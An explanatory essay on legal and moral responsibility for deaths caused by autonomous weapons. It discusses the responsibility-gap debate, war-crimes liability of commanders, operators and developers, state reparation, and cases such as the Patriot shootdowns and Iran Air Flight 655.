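# State responsibility and individual criminal liability for harms caused by autonomous weapons

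## How a killing by an autonomous weapon can leave no one answerable

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without a human operator carrying out those steps. When one kills people it should not have killed, international law offers two ways to hold someone answerable. A court can try a person for a war crime, a serious violation of the laws of war for which individuals can be prosecuted. Other states can also hold the state that used the weapon responsible and demand that it make reparation for the harm. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for about twenty years over whether these weapons will cause deaths for which nobody is to blame, and what should follow if they do.

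Governments now share a provisional description of an autonomous weapon. It appears in paragraph 25 of a report adopted on 4 September 2026 by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons discuss the subject. As quoted in Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the paragraph covers any weapon, or set of weapons, that together with the technology working alongside it can identify, choose and attack a target with fatal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In a United Nations transcript of the session, the chair explains that the test is what the weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a missile battery with an automatic mode qualifies even if its makers expected crews to fire it by hand. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous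 Weapon Systems* points out that a distant sensor might count as part of the weapon merely because it can feed data into an attack. If it is that unclear what belongs to the weapon, it is also unclear which people contributed to what it did.

Such weapons are already in service. Older ones fire at incoming munitions with a crew nearby, while newer designs recognise more complex targets, are more mobile and can work in swarms, according to *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX. Armed forces also use AI to propose targets that a human then approves. The Israeli military has done this with Gospel and Lavender, which the legal scholar Marta Bo discusses in the *Harvard National Security Journal*.

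### Two bodies of law and one airliner

A civilian death does not by itself prove that anyone broke the law. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars are fought, forbids attacks aimed at civilians, attacks that do not distinguish civilians from fighters, and attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm relative to the military advantage. It also requires attackers to take precautions. But it permits civilian deaths that are incidental to a lawful attack and not excessive.

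Under criminal law, individuals are punished based on what they did and their state of mind (*mens rea*). A state is responsible if the conduct was its own and broke an international obligation, and it then owes reparation, such as compensation or a formal apology. An officer and a state can both be held responsible for the same event, and punishing the officer or obtaining reparation from the state does not release the other.

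A hypothetical case helps to distinguish the two. A state at war stations an autonomous air-defence system near a civil air route, and the battery commander switches it on. The system shoots down an airliner, killing everyone aboard. The case has four versions, which differ only in what people knew and did beforehand.

- (a) The commander meant to kill civilians. She knew the airliner was due and set the system so that it would treat the aircraft as hostile.
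- (b) The commander knew of a serious risk of misidentification and went ahead. She had read test results in which the system confused climbing airliners with bombers.
- (c) The commander carelessly failed to learn of the risk. The same test results lay in a file that any competent officer in her post would have opened.
- (d) Everyone followed sound procedures and the system still erred. The designers had tested it properly, the commander had checked the flight plans, and an unusual radar picture produced a mistake that nobody had foreseen.

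Version (a) is morally easy, since the weapon is simply the murderer's tool. Version (d) is the one that resembles what philosophers call a responsibility gap: a wrong for which we cannot fairly blame any human being. (The legal counterpart, a serious harm for which no person or state has to answer in law, goes by the name of an accountability gap.)

### From learning machines to killer robots

The idea of a responsibility gap comes from a paper about civilian machines, Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). It starts from the widely accepted principle that people are responsible only for what they control. This principle works well enough for ordinary machines. An operator who follows the manual is responsible for what the machine does, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from its specification. The principle is harder to apply to learning machines because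 they keep changing their own rules after they leave the factory. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that studies the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this. A machine that learns by trial and error also has to make errors, so a mistake does not necessarily mean the design was faulty.

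Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility. He noted in passing that societies use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Spreading the cost this way does not establish who is guilty.

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) applies the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. Sparrow stipulates that nothing malfunctioned. The machine had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the bombing would frighten onlookers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI made the decision.

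Sparrow insists that someone must be responsible for deaths in war. He argues that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided on the death and why. He adds that there must be someone for the rules of war to bind, and that without identifiable culprits there would be no prosecutions to deter the next atrocity. He accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes no one is to blame. But he objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to find a responsible person, and concludes that an army that respects the rules of just war may not use them at all.

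He then considers who might be responsible, starting with the programmers. They are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. If they warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, the buyer took on the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience will make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their grown children do.

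The commander seems a better candidate, but punishing her becomes more unfair as the weapon becomes more autonomous. Officers already answer for shells that land off target, because they accepted that risk when they gave the order to fire. Sparrow grants that the same rule may cover the new weapons if "autonomous" means only "not fully predictable". But armies want these weapons for their ability to choose targets well, not for their unpredictability. If the weapon really does the choosing, the commander's order influences what it attacks without determining it, and she would be punished for a decision she did not control.

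The remaining candidate is the machine itself, but holding it responsible makes sense only if we could punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires suffering. Scrapping a robot or locking it up would punish it only if it suffered in a way that would move us to pity, and that would leave us owing it amends if we had punished the wrong robot. A machine that met these conditions would be a moral person, so sending it to die in a soldier's place would have no moral advantage.

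Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough that adults do not control his actions but too immature to bear the blame for them. We can still hold the commander responsible for everything the weapon does, but then we wrong her to avoid wronging the dead. Sparrow calls deploying the weapon unethical because it is unfair to one or the other.

He did not think that requiring human approval of each strike would solve the problem for long, because combat keeps getting faster and enemies can jam the link to the operator. Approval can also involve little independent judgment, since a pilot who fires at an icon marked "hostile" depends on the software that drew the icon. Lavender is a present-day example. Bo cites a report in which a source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to check that it was male.

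Sparrow's argument is limited in two ways when applied to the airliner. First, it concerns a machine that acts for reasons of its own, whereas the air-defence system misinterprets radar data. Sparrow himself says that existing weapons remain comparable to long-range weapons that may go astray, so by his reasoning a commander who switches on a present-day battery is probably closer to the gunner than to the adult who sends out a child soldier. Second, he considers whether the programmer, the commander or the machine could be answerable, but not whether the state could.

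### Is the commander really out of control?

Some critics dispute Sparrow's premise that autonomy makes a moral difference. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute, calls much of the ethical anxiety about military AI misplaced. It argues that long-range artillery, strategic bombing and precision missiles each put more distance between those who use force and those who suffer it, and that AI continues the trend. The point about distance is fair, but Sparrow's worry is about who chooses the target, and a distant gunner still makes that choice.

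In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Johannes Himmelreich (2019) accepts that responsibility requires control but argues that the commander has it. On his definition, you control an outcome if you can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome occurs if you give the order and does not occur if you don't. A commander who sends a weapon to patrol a region does not control whether it bombs a particular column, but she does control the broader outcome that it goes out and strikes some targets or none. Himmelreich compares her to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason.

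The killer's aims are wicked but the commander's may be good, so Himmelreich adds the example of a mountain-rescue leader who orders a risky attempt in which both the climber and a ranger die. The leader must answer for the decision, even if she deserves no blame for it.

Himmelreich's argument works well for version (b), where the commander knowingly ran the risk. It establishes less in version (d). Because the commander could have left the system off, she owes the families an explanation and perhaps an apology, but the argument gives no ground for calling her guilty. Himmelreich treats control as one necessary condition among others, and what she knew or could have known is a separate matter. Sparrow's position is closer to Himmelreich's than their conclusions suggest. Sparrow never denied that commanders control deployment, only that this makes it fair to punish them for whatever the machine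 then selects.

Others want to keep humans responsible with fewer qualifications. Nathan Gabriel Wood (2024) holds that in almost all cases one or more people are plainly responsible for the decision to deploy and for everything that follows from it. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, locates responsibility in the military chain of command instead of in a single officer, and so rejects Sparrow's method of ruling out candidates one at a time. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that the technology opens a gap, arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can take in new kinds of machine. Even if Tigard is right, someone still has to tell the families in version (d) who will answer for the deaths.

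### Must there be someone to blame?

*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller 2015) disputes two parts of the argument. The first is Sparrow's claim that a half-autonomous agent, such as a child soldier, shields those who send it out from responsibility. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa for decades, and nobody doubts that its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are responsible for what those children did. The paper argues that giving a weapon to someone who is nearly but not quite competent to use it is negligent, and that whoever does so is responsible for the result. For robots, the responsible people will usually include senior officers and politicians.

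Simpson and Müller also argue against the demand that somebody be blameworthy for every wrongful-looking death. Engineers design a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather, and Simpson and Müller call this required degree of reliability the tolerance level. If the bridge fails in conditions it should have withstood, the designer, the inspector or an overloaded truck's driver is at fault. If a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, possibly nobody is, because building for that flood would have wasted resources that others needed more. A weapon can have a tolerance level too, and civilians may die through failures beyond it although everyone did what morality required, which is almost exactly version (d).

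Simpson and Müller argue that whether that is acceptable depends on whether the risk is fair. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so about 40 are expected to die. Halving everyone's risk would reduce the expected deaths to 20. Another policy would reduce them to 11, by nearly removing the risk for 19 million people while raising it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. That policy saves more lives but is still objectionable, because it puts a minority in greater danger to protect the rest. Simpson and Müller compare robots to a third policy, which removes the risk for ten million people and halves it for the other ten million, so that everyone is safer even though the benefits are unequal. This is their reply to the objection that robots spare one side's soldiers while endangering the other side's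 civilians.

The reply holds only if civilians are safer than they would be facing an all-human force, and if the remaining risk is as low as the technology allows. Simpson and Müller admit that the comparison with human forces is hard. It may be impossible for now because, as Bo points out, states have not agreed on a tolerable error rate and statistics on human targeting mistakes are lacking. Simpson and Müller are most confident about places where civilians seldom go or are easy to recognise. The airliner case does not fit either description well, since it takes place beside a civil air route and supposes that recognition has failed.

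Their argument also shifts attention from the commander to public authorities. Governments must set the tolerance level, test the weapons and license them, and a government that fails to regulate is itself to blame for deaths that regulation should have prevented. Compensation may be due even when no one is to blame. If a malaria drug causes hallucinations in no more patients than the tolerance level allows, the company did no wrong in selling it, but it may still owe compensation to those it harmed. Simpson and Müller note that law can go further and make someone liable for every failure, without implying moral fault. If the state is treated like the company, it would owe compensation in version (d) even though no one is culpable, which is close to what the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes under the name of "war torts".

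### Blaming an army

Sparrow looks for a responsible party among individuals and machines. In *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, Isaac Taylor (2021) agrees that in some cases no individual will be responsible, but argues that the search should not stop there. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, many philosophers think that an organisation of humans can also be an agent, and may bear responsibility when each member's share looks too small for the wrong. Taylor proposes assigning responsibility to the groups within the military-industrial complex and to the complex as a whole, which might close the responsibility gap or at least reduce its harmful effects.

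Even in air strikes without autonomous weapons, everyone involved can have an excuse for civilian deaths. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how the analyst can feel that the commander forced an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander believes the information was good. Bo concludes that nobody should accept such gaps in responsibility as inevitable, whether a machine or a human made the last mistake.

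Taylor has since become more doubtful. In a 2024 paper, Taylor examined several models of collective responsibility and found them "of limited use" for AI. Some do not fit the case, and even where a group is responsible in the relevant sense, that may not solve the problems of having no responsible individual. How much this matters depends on what people want from responsibility. A court cannot imprison an army, and relatives who want a guilty person will not find one in an institution. If they want an explanation, compensation and a change in procedures, a state can provide more of these than a battery commander can.

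Esther Reed's *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Reed argues that when no individual can be held accountable, the world needs a way to impute accountability by attributing a violation to a person or institution that may not have committed the act itself. Unlike Simpson and Müller, she keeps Sparrow's demand for human accountability for every killing. She expects such a mechanism to be hard to build, since many of the states that would have to agree to it have reasons to avoid being governed.

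## When commanders, operators and developers can be prosecuted

When an autonomous weapon kills someone, the accused's state of mind is usually the hardest thing for a war crimes prosecutor to prove. How hard it is depends partly on which treaty the court applies.

### Intent, knowledge and risk

Article 85 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, makes it a crime to attack civilians "wilfully" if the attack causes death or serious injury. Under the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, "wilfully" includes recklessness, so the crime covers someone who is unsure whether civilians will die but accepts that they may. It does not cover someone who carelessly never considers that possibility.

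Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires "intent and knowledge". For a consequence such as death, the accused must have meant to cause it or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events.

Bo (2022) compares the two standards in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Both cover a person who aims at civilians or is virtually certain that civilians will be hit. Recklessness, in which a person sees a risk and takes it, is enough under the Protocol but not under the Statute. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Statute covers *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a possible harm and reconciles herself to it. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the ICC declined to extend liability that far in the case of Germain Katanga,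 a Congolese militia leader. Later judges are free to depart from that reading, and Bo treats the question as open.

Establishing the prohibited act is also difficult. Bo imagines a weapon programmed to attack tanks that hits a bus full of civilians, though nobody aimed at the bus. IHL forbids indiscriminate attacks, but neither treaty makes failing to distinguish civilians from fighters a separate crime. Both criminalise attacks directed at civilians and attacks expected to do excessive civilian harm. International judges have worked around this by treating indiscriminate attacks as attacks directed at civilians, first at the Yugoslavia tribunal and more recently at the ICC, in the case of Bosco Ntaganda. Bo finds this approach awkward because failing to aim properly differs from aiming at civilians, and the state of mind behind it is usually a willingness to take risks.

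An operator who watches the weapon go wrong and does nothing may be criminally liable. Most national criminal codes treat a failure to act like an act if the person had a legal duty to step in, and Protocol I obliges states to repress serious breaches that result from such failures. The drafters of the Rome Statute deleted a general provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about the effect of the deletion. Bo argues that operators do have a duty to act, because IHL requires those carrying out an attack to suspend it when they expect it to be unlawful. But a court could convict an operator only if they were able to intervene.

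### Superiors, and the missing subordinate

Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish her subordinates' crimes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if she had effective control over the forces that committed the crime, knew or should have known of it, and failed to take reasonable measures. She need not have wanted the crime to happen. But a subordinate must have committed a crime, and a weapon cannot commit one because it has no state of mind.

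That is the first of four objections in *Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Second, if one robot mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it is unclear whether commanders are on notice about that robot only or about every robot running the same software. Third, nobody can punish a machine, and it may act too fast for anyone to prevent the attack. Fourth, commanders may lose effective control when communications fail. Human Rights Watch worries most about the period before the first warning, when a weapon could repeat an unlawful attack and no human would have had a duty to stop it.

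The legal scholar Jens Ohlin thinks the doctrine can be extended to autonomous weapons. According to Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Ohlin traces it to the Nuremberg trials, where the instrument of the crime was a bureaucracy. He argues that the commander's control over that instrument is what matters, whatever the subordinate's intent, and that an autonomous system is comparable to officials exercising discretion. Dickinson doubts that anyone has effective control over a complex weapon in the way a minister does over a department. Ohlin's theory also requires the commander to have been at least reckless, so it would not cover one who was merely careless.

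### Developers

A programmer who deliberately writes software to attack civilians can be as guilty as a commander who orders such an attack. If a developer had no such intent, a prosecutor would probably turn to aiding and abetting. But that charge requires someone to have committed a crime, and Dickinson, following the political theorist Heather Roff, points out that the doctrines of accomplice liability assume at least one person had a guilty mind. The Rome Statute also requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A company that sells a poor target classifier to make money does not have that purpose. Developers also tend to know less than operators about where the weapon will be used, which makes intent harder to prove.

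Timing can also make it harder to prosecute developers, because a war crime must have a connection to an armed conflict and engineers may finish their work years before the war begins. Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack examined in a 2014 article whether developers can be liable for war crimes at all. A prosecutor could argue that the crime takes place when the weapon fires, during the war, and that the earlier programming contributed to it. SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes a similar debate over whether the duty to take precautions starts with the attack or reaches back to the programming phase. Including the programming phase would put more people under the duty, but neither treaty makes a breach of it a war crime in itself.

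### The four versions of the airliner

In version (a), where the commander set the system to treat the airliner as hostile, she is guilty under either treaty, and the weapon's autonomy is no defence. Her superiors may also be liable if they should have known, because here a human subordinate has committed a crime.

Version (b), where she knew of a serious risk and went ahead, is disputed. Under Protocol I the prosecution has a good case, provided the court accepts that firing on a misidentified aircraft counts as attacking civilians. The ICC would probably acquit her on the *Katanga* reading, because she foresaw a risk and not a near-certainty. The United States is not a party to Protocol I or the ICC's Rome Statute, so an American officer would more likely face a court-martial under US law.

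This version is also simpler than most real cases would be, because the commander had read the test results. In another article, summarised in the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, Marta Bo argues that courts could read the Statute to include risk-taking but would still acquit in most situations where humans and machines share targeting. Working with the machine changes what people notice and foresee, and operators who do not foresee the danger cannot have accepted it.

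In version (c), the commander never opened the file. She has committed no war crime, because carelessness meets neither standard. The "should have known" test in Article 28 describes her, but it applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and none did. Some commentators would criminalise negligence here, while others, including Rebecca Crootof, oppose this. National military law can go further than the treaties. In the United States, for example, negligent dereliction of duty is an offence.

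Nobody is guilty in version (d), just as nobody would be if a human crew had read the radar and made the same blameless mistake.

### Why Human Rights Watch wants a ban

*Mind the Gap* starts from the purposes of punishment. The prospect of a trial deters offenders and potential imitators. A conviction also gives victims recognition that someone wronged them and that their lives counted. Singling out a guilty person spares everyone else on that side from collective blame, which can feed revenge. The Geneva Conventions also oblige states to prosecute grave breaches, and human rights law gives victims a right to a remedy. Human Rights Watch accepts that responsibility could be assigned "relatively easily" to the state that used the weapon, but it is concerned with individuals, and quotes the Nuremberg Tribunal's remark that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities".

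If criminal trials fail, victims might sue. Human Rights Watch examines this option mainly in the United States, whose courts have a reputation for favouring claimants. The US government is immune from claims that arise abroad, from combat activities, or from policy choices, which probably include the choice of weapon. After the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the immunity for combat activities prevented the passengers' heirs from suing the government, and the manufacturer of the air-defence weapon was also immune. Relatives in the airliner case would face the same obstacle if the battery were American.

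Even without immunity, claimants would have to prove that the weapon was defective. A court can infer a defect when a car's brakes fail, but not when a weapon kills a civilian, because a weapon that works as designed may lawfully kill some civilians. A no-fault scheme would compensate the family without this proof. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would agree to such a scheme, and rejects it as a substitute for accountability because compensation without a finding of fault condemns no one and does little to deter future harm.

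*Mind the Gap* recommends that states prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, by treaty and in national law. It does not propose new crimes or lower standards of proof. It argues that permitting the weapons only in places without civilians would not work, and cites the example of cluster munitions. Their defenders used to describe strikes on isolated targets in the desert, but even generally responsible armies later used them widely in populated areas.

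Human Rights Watch's argument is weak where it compares robots with human soldiers. It calls a robot's act "criminal" if the act would be a crime when done with intent, and observes that a court can try a soldier who commits such a crime. But a court could not convict a soldier who did the same thing by honest mistake, so for errors of recognition, replacing the soldier with a machine does not remove anyone who would have been guilty. The argument is stronger for a weapon that fires on people who are plainly surrendering. A soldier who did that would usually have no excuse, so replacing him does remove someone a court could convict. The argument for a ban also needs the premise that a state should give up a weapon because its errors cannot be punished, even if it makes fewer of them than soldiers do. Human Rights Watch thinks robots are unlikely to outperform humans in such judgments, so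 on its view a ban would not mean accepting more deaths to keep prosecution possible.

By 2026 campaigners were concentrating on human control. The international campaign Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered to the GGE on 4 March, that "meaningful responsibility and accountability can only be possible" where humans have meaningful control over weapons. It regards users' understanding of how a system functions as a key part of control, and welcomed measures to improve it.

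Human Rights Watch told the same group that it wanted prohibitions on systems that inherently lack such control and on systems that target people, as well as positive obligations. It also asked states to restore a clause requiring a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for its use. That clause could help prosecutors, since a traceable system would leave better evidence of what a commander could have foreseen. Neither statement includes a call for wider prosecution. When the GGE finished its work in September, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the adopted text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

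These proposals might not forbid the battery in the airliner case. It targets aircraft, so a ban on targeting people may not apply. Whether it is under meaningful human control depends on how much of its operation the crew can see and stop.

### The person who decides to use it

Many military lawyers think that people are legally responsible for what autonomous weapons do. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual, quoted in Drake's *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, states that weapons have no legal obligations and that "it is persons who must comply with the law of war". Michael Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer, argued in a 2013 reply to critics of the weapons that a human still decides how to program them. In his view, anyone who programs one to commit war crimes is accountable, and so is a superior who knew or should have known and let it happen. Charles Dunlap, a retired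 US Air Force general and lawyer, asked in the title of a 2016 article whether the accountability debate was "much ado about nothing". He too focuses on the person who decides to deploy the weapon, and on whether that person had good reason to expect it to operate lawfully.

This resolves version (a) and gives investigators a suspect in version (b), although it does not settle whether recklessness is enough at the ICC. It helps less in version (c), because the liability of Schmitt's superior depends on a human programmer having committed a crime, and in version (c) no human did. These lawyers identify no defendant in version (d) and think the law does not need one, because an accident is not a crime.

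Dickinson, a law professor at George Washington University, accepts more of the critics' case, agreeing that criminal law will often fail when autonomous weapons cause harm. She recommends what she calls administrative accountability, which consists of military inquiries, discipline short of prosecution, and changes to procedure. Her main example is the US air strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015, which killed 42 people. The gunship had left early without its list of protected sites, its video link failed, and senior officers who had the list approved the target without noticing that the coordinates were the hospital's. Military investigators found violations of the law of war but no war crimes. Sixteen service members, including a general, received penalties ranging from removal from command to reprimands and retraining, and the defence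 secretary ordered reviews of training and rules of engagement.

This is probably the most realistic response to version (c). A commander who ignored a file of test results could lose her post without anyone having to prove intent. In version (d) an inquiry could explain the error and lead to changes in the software or procedures, but there would be no reason to discipline her. Dickinson acknowledges that the armed forces have wide discretion over whether to act, and that those in charge may not be independent. The military-law expert Eugene Fidell criticised the Kunduz inquiry for being held in private and recommended a court of inquiry that would hear much of the evidence in public.

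### What happened after the Patriot shootdowns

As of December 2026, no one appears to have been prosecuted for harm caused by an autonomous weapon. The closest record of how armed forces treat such errors comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified it as a radar-homing missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found many contributing causes, including a fault in the aircraft's identification system that its crew did not know about. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had a poor picture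 of the airspace. The system's criteria for recognising missiles drew on models from all over the world and were far too broad for the known Iraqi threat. Patriot crews had also learned to react quickly and trust the system.

The Patriot crew had complied with the rules of engagement. American investigators found no negligence by the crew, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew's case therefore resembles version (d). The people who chose the recognition criteria and designed the training may have been closer to version (c), since the Iraqi threat was known beforehand. The Ministry of Defence's published recommendations deal with equipment, planning and doctrine.

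On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how the crews of two batteries and the staff of a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, grew more confident as they heard each other's reports, and fired on the command centre's order. Dickinson, relying on the analyst Paul Scharre, writes instead that the operators readied the battery while it was in automatic mode, and it fired without further human action. If that is right, this death came very close to a killing by an autonomous weapon. US Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, agreed, saying "I personally do not hold these young men responsible".

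The two shootdowns suggest that armed forces tend to treat such errors as faults in a system. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's failures, and Dickinson credits its report with significant bureaucratic reforms. Neither shootdown tested the law of war crimes against civilians, because the dead were allied airmen.

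## When the state must pay, and Crootof's war torts proposal

Nobody stood trial over the Patriot shootdowns. A state can still owe reparation for such deaths, because its responsibility does not depend on anyone's guilt. But the state must have broken a rule, which seriously limits its responsibility when soldiers used the weapon with care.

### Attribution, breach and reparation

The general rules are in the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but states and courts regularly rely on them as a statement of customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an act or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

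What an autonomous weapon does is usually easy to attribute to the state that deploys it. Geiss (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a paper for the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, that the weapon's actions are the state's conduct because a member of its armed forces decides to deploy it. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is "responsible for all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", including acts that exceed a soldier's orders, and must pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". The United States is not a party to the Protocol and, according to Crootof (2016) in *War Torts*, denies responsibility for soldiers' private acts unless it trained or supervised them badly. Attribution is also less certain when an armed group uses the weapon.

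A state that has committed a breach must make full reparation. This can mean restitution (restoring the earlier situation), compensation, or satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement or an apology. Restitution is impossible for the passengers who died in the airliner case, so their families would seek compensation and an acknowledgement. The Commission did not divide state responsibility into civil and criminal kinds, and a claimant state does not have to show that any officer had a guilty mind.

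### When a mistake breaches nothing

Breach is harder to establish. According to Geiss, a state violates some rules whenever certain outward facts are present, while others also require intent, recklessness or negligence, and it is not fully settled which rules require such fault. Geiss's example resembles version (d) of the airliner case, in which a thoroughly tested weapon unexpectedly does something the laws of war forbid, although the commander was neither malicious nor negligent. If the rule requires fault, the state may not have breached it.

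IHL excuses an attacker's mistake only if it was honest and a reasonable person could have made it. But *The Case for War Torts* (Crootof 2022) points out that the confusion of war produces many mistakes like that. Other duties do little to cover such mistakes. States must review new weapons, but the review covers only whether forces can use the weapon lawfully and sets no safety standard. Attackers must take feasible precautions, but the US Law of War Manual maintains that "mere poor military judgment", including accidents that kill civilians, does not by itself violate that duty.

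Albader (2023) argues more firmly that a state cannot escape responsibility when a malfunction leads to a violation of international law, but this does not settle when a malfunction counts as a violation. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022), Magdalena Pacholska argues that military AI raises no unique issues for state responsibility. This seems right about breach, since a human gunner's reasonable mistake raises the same difficulty.

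In version (a) of the airliner case, where the commander meant to kill civilians, the state is plainly responsible. It is very probably responsible in version (b) too, because a commander who knows that the system confuses airliners with bombers, and adds no check, has not taken feasible precautions. State responsibility adds most in version (c). The commander who never opened the file committed no war crime, but her mistake was not a reasonable one, so the state probably broke the law although no individual did so criminally. (It could still argue, along the lines of the US manual, that this was only poor judgment.)

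In version (d), where everyone followed sound procedures, there is probably no breach of IHL and so no duty to make reparation. The families' government could claim a breach of another treaty, such as one protecting civil aviation, but only if that treaty can be breached without fault.

### Who can collect

Victims' families may receive nothing even when the breach is clear. The claim ordinarily belongs to their state, which may choose not to pursue it in order to keep good relations with the other side, or may waive it in a peace treaty. If the state does receive money, it has no duty to pass it on to the families. The Lieber Institute's *Reparations for War* (2022) calls reparations between states "few and far between", and cites the Falklands war between Britain and Argentina as a case where claims were settled or waived. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in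 its casebook that the traditional rules give individual victims no right to compensation, although human rights law requires direct reparation for a growing number of violations.

A willing government also needs a court that can hear its claim, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states consent. By Crootof's 2016 count, 72 of the UN's 193 members had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, but China, France, Russia and the United States had not. If the families sue in their own country's courts, the foreign state can usually plead immunity. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) says that states have near blanket immunity from civil claims over wartime losses, and argues that the policy reasons behind this immunity do not justify it.

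Proof is also a problem for claimants, because the state that fired has the radar recordings, the software and the test files. Bo adds that errors by autonomous weapons are likely to come from a series of linked human and mechanical errors, so there may be no single failure for a claimant to find.

### Iran Air Flight 655

The closest real case involved most of these obstacles. On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* entered Iranian waters while pursuing Iranian gunboats that had fired on it. The ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard, including 66 children. Its new combat system, Aegis, could operate with considerable autonomy but was in a semi-autonomous mode, so the crew had to authorise the shot.

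In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) writes that Aegis marked the airliner with the icon of an Iranian fighter, and that the crew fired despite conflicting data (a fighter, for instance, is half the size of a passenger plane). Crootof considers a primary cause to be automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's conclusion. On this account the case resembles version (c), because a more careful crew could have noticed the conflict. The US investigation called it "a tragic and regrettable accident", which is closer to version (d). Whether the United States had breached any obligation depended partly on which description was right.

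Iran sued the United States in the International Court of Justice, alleging violations of several treaties and of the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, and asked for reparation. The United States contested the court's jurisdiction, then settled in 1996 before the court decided the case, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. It never admitted fault, and the Navy never publicly punished anyone. In substance the payment was *ex gratia*, made without admitting any legal duty to pay.

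Soon after the shootdown, while Iran was calling it a "massacre" and a "criminal act" at the United Nations, the United States had offered the families compensation. Crootof thinks the Americans resisted the moral blame rather than the payment, and that states might accept a duty to pay if the law clearly separated that duty from guilt.

### What Crootof proposed in 2016

Crootof's 2016 article starts from the same gap in criminal law that Human Rights Watch describes, and gives examples in which an autonomous weapon sinks a cruise ship or destroys a village although nobody acted wilfully. But Crootof thinks a ban is unlikely to succeed and might be harmful, since such weapons may prove more humane than soldiers.

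Crootof also opposes closing the gap by making negligence a war crime. Azerbaijan and the Netherlands, among others, already do this in national law, and Geoffrey Corn has proposed "procurement responsibility" for officials who buy weapons with foreseeable defects. She argues that accidents are routine in war, so a negligence standard would turn nearly every commander into a potential war criminal. Prosecutors would then either bring no cases or appear to choose them for political reasons, and convictions would lose their moral force. Courts would also struggle to explain why carelessness with an autonomous weapon is a crime while equally deadly carelessness with a howitzer is not.

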